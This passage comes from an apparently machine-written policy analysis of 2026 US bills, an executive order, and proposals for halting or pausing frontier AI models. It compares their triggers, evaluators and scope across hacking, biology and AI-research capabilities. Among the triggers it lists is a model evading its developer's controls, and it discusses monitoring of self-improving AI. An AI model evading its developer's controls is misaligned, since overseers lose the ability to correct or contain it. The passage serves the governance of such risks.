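The answer is probably yes for four of them, because their powers concern dangerous models or emergencies, and a model can be dangerous even if it crosses the line in only one domain. Much would depend on the tests and standards regulators chose.

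Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, and any one of these would be enough. This test is much harder to meet than a capability threshold. A model like Astra could be rated Critical while its developer kept it in a sealed laboratory, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the harm was imminent. Skill at AI research isn't on the list, so it could never justify an order by itself.

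Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. This would give the government the early information it needs to decide whether to look at other companies. According to Politico's description, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, companies may pay these evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. A company could presumably still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

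The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would be the broadest in ordinary times, because every advanced model would need approval before release. This licensing resembles the option of letting developers test their way out of a halt, except that no trigger is needed. But it applies at release, and Astra was a problem for OpenAI before then.

The SAFE AI Act would cover more. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external use. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. No other bill discussed here comes as close to a wide halt. A limit on inputs such as computing power would resemble a halt by scale, while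 a limit on the growth of hacking ability could apply to one domain. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it effectively ban fully automated AI research.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which suggests a halt on one model or lineage. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, about four times as long as Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted. During that time the government could stop the model that had crossed the line, but it would not yet have the bill's full system for testing that model's rivals.

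The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A commentary on the July version, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with audits, incident reports and an emergency power. Better visibility could still help the government decide whom to halt, because it could more easily tell whether one developer or several had a problem.

A cyber advance at one company has already led the US government to act on the whole industry, though not to halt it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Anthropic's development of Mythos prompted the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI. The order set up a formally voluntary system, which the think tank considers licensing in practice. The lobbying firm ML Strategies notes that the order's definition of a "covered frontier model" relies on classified benchmarks, so the public can't tell whether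 a very high score in one domain would be enough for the order to cover a model.

### Conditional pauses and international proposals

Several proposals for pausing AI cover only one domain, and it is AI research rather than hacking or biology. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or temporarily stop development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Frontier developers in general would take part. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July asked for an international effort to pace automated AI development.

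A wide scope makes more sense for this domain than for the others. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could help its developer cross thresholds in hacking and biology soon afterwards, and the developer's rivals would have a strong incentive to catch up. But verification would be hard, because much of the relevant work looks like ordinary programming. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking would provide evidence for triggering a halt but wouldn't impose one.

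Other proposals don't depend on a particular domain. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction can build AI above a specified level of capability. The limit would bind every developer there, and a general measure could determine which models exceeded it. This would avoid arguments over whether one company's virology score should stop another company's coding model, but it could miss a specialised model that was exceptionally good at hacking and ordinary at everything else. The proposal is tentative, and would begin with American rules and expand them into international coordination. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* starts with an international effort instead.

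*Rolling thresholds for AGI scaling regulation* proposes putting all frontier companies on one schedule of training, evaluation and approval, enforced through access to markets. All of them would stop for testing at the same points, whether or not anybody had crossed a threshold, which would remove much of the advantage a rival gains when one company halts. However, developers would sometimes wait when nothing was wrong, and a dangerous ability that appeared between two evaluations could still go unnoticed until the next one.

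*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a pause when a model fails a set of tests for sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so dangerous capabilities in one domain could be enough to trigger it. The paper recommends a very high danger threshold because a pause is so intrusive. The developer would stop training the model, and all participants, including the developer, would stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Participants would also have to agree in advance not to open-source frontier models, since nobody can restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded.

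Whether a halt would bind anyone depends on which of four versions developers adopted. The weakest relies on public pressure, and the others on an agreement between developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or a law. In a survey the paper cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the statement they rated didn't cover what rival companies should do.
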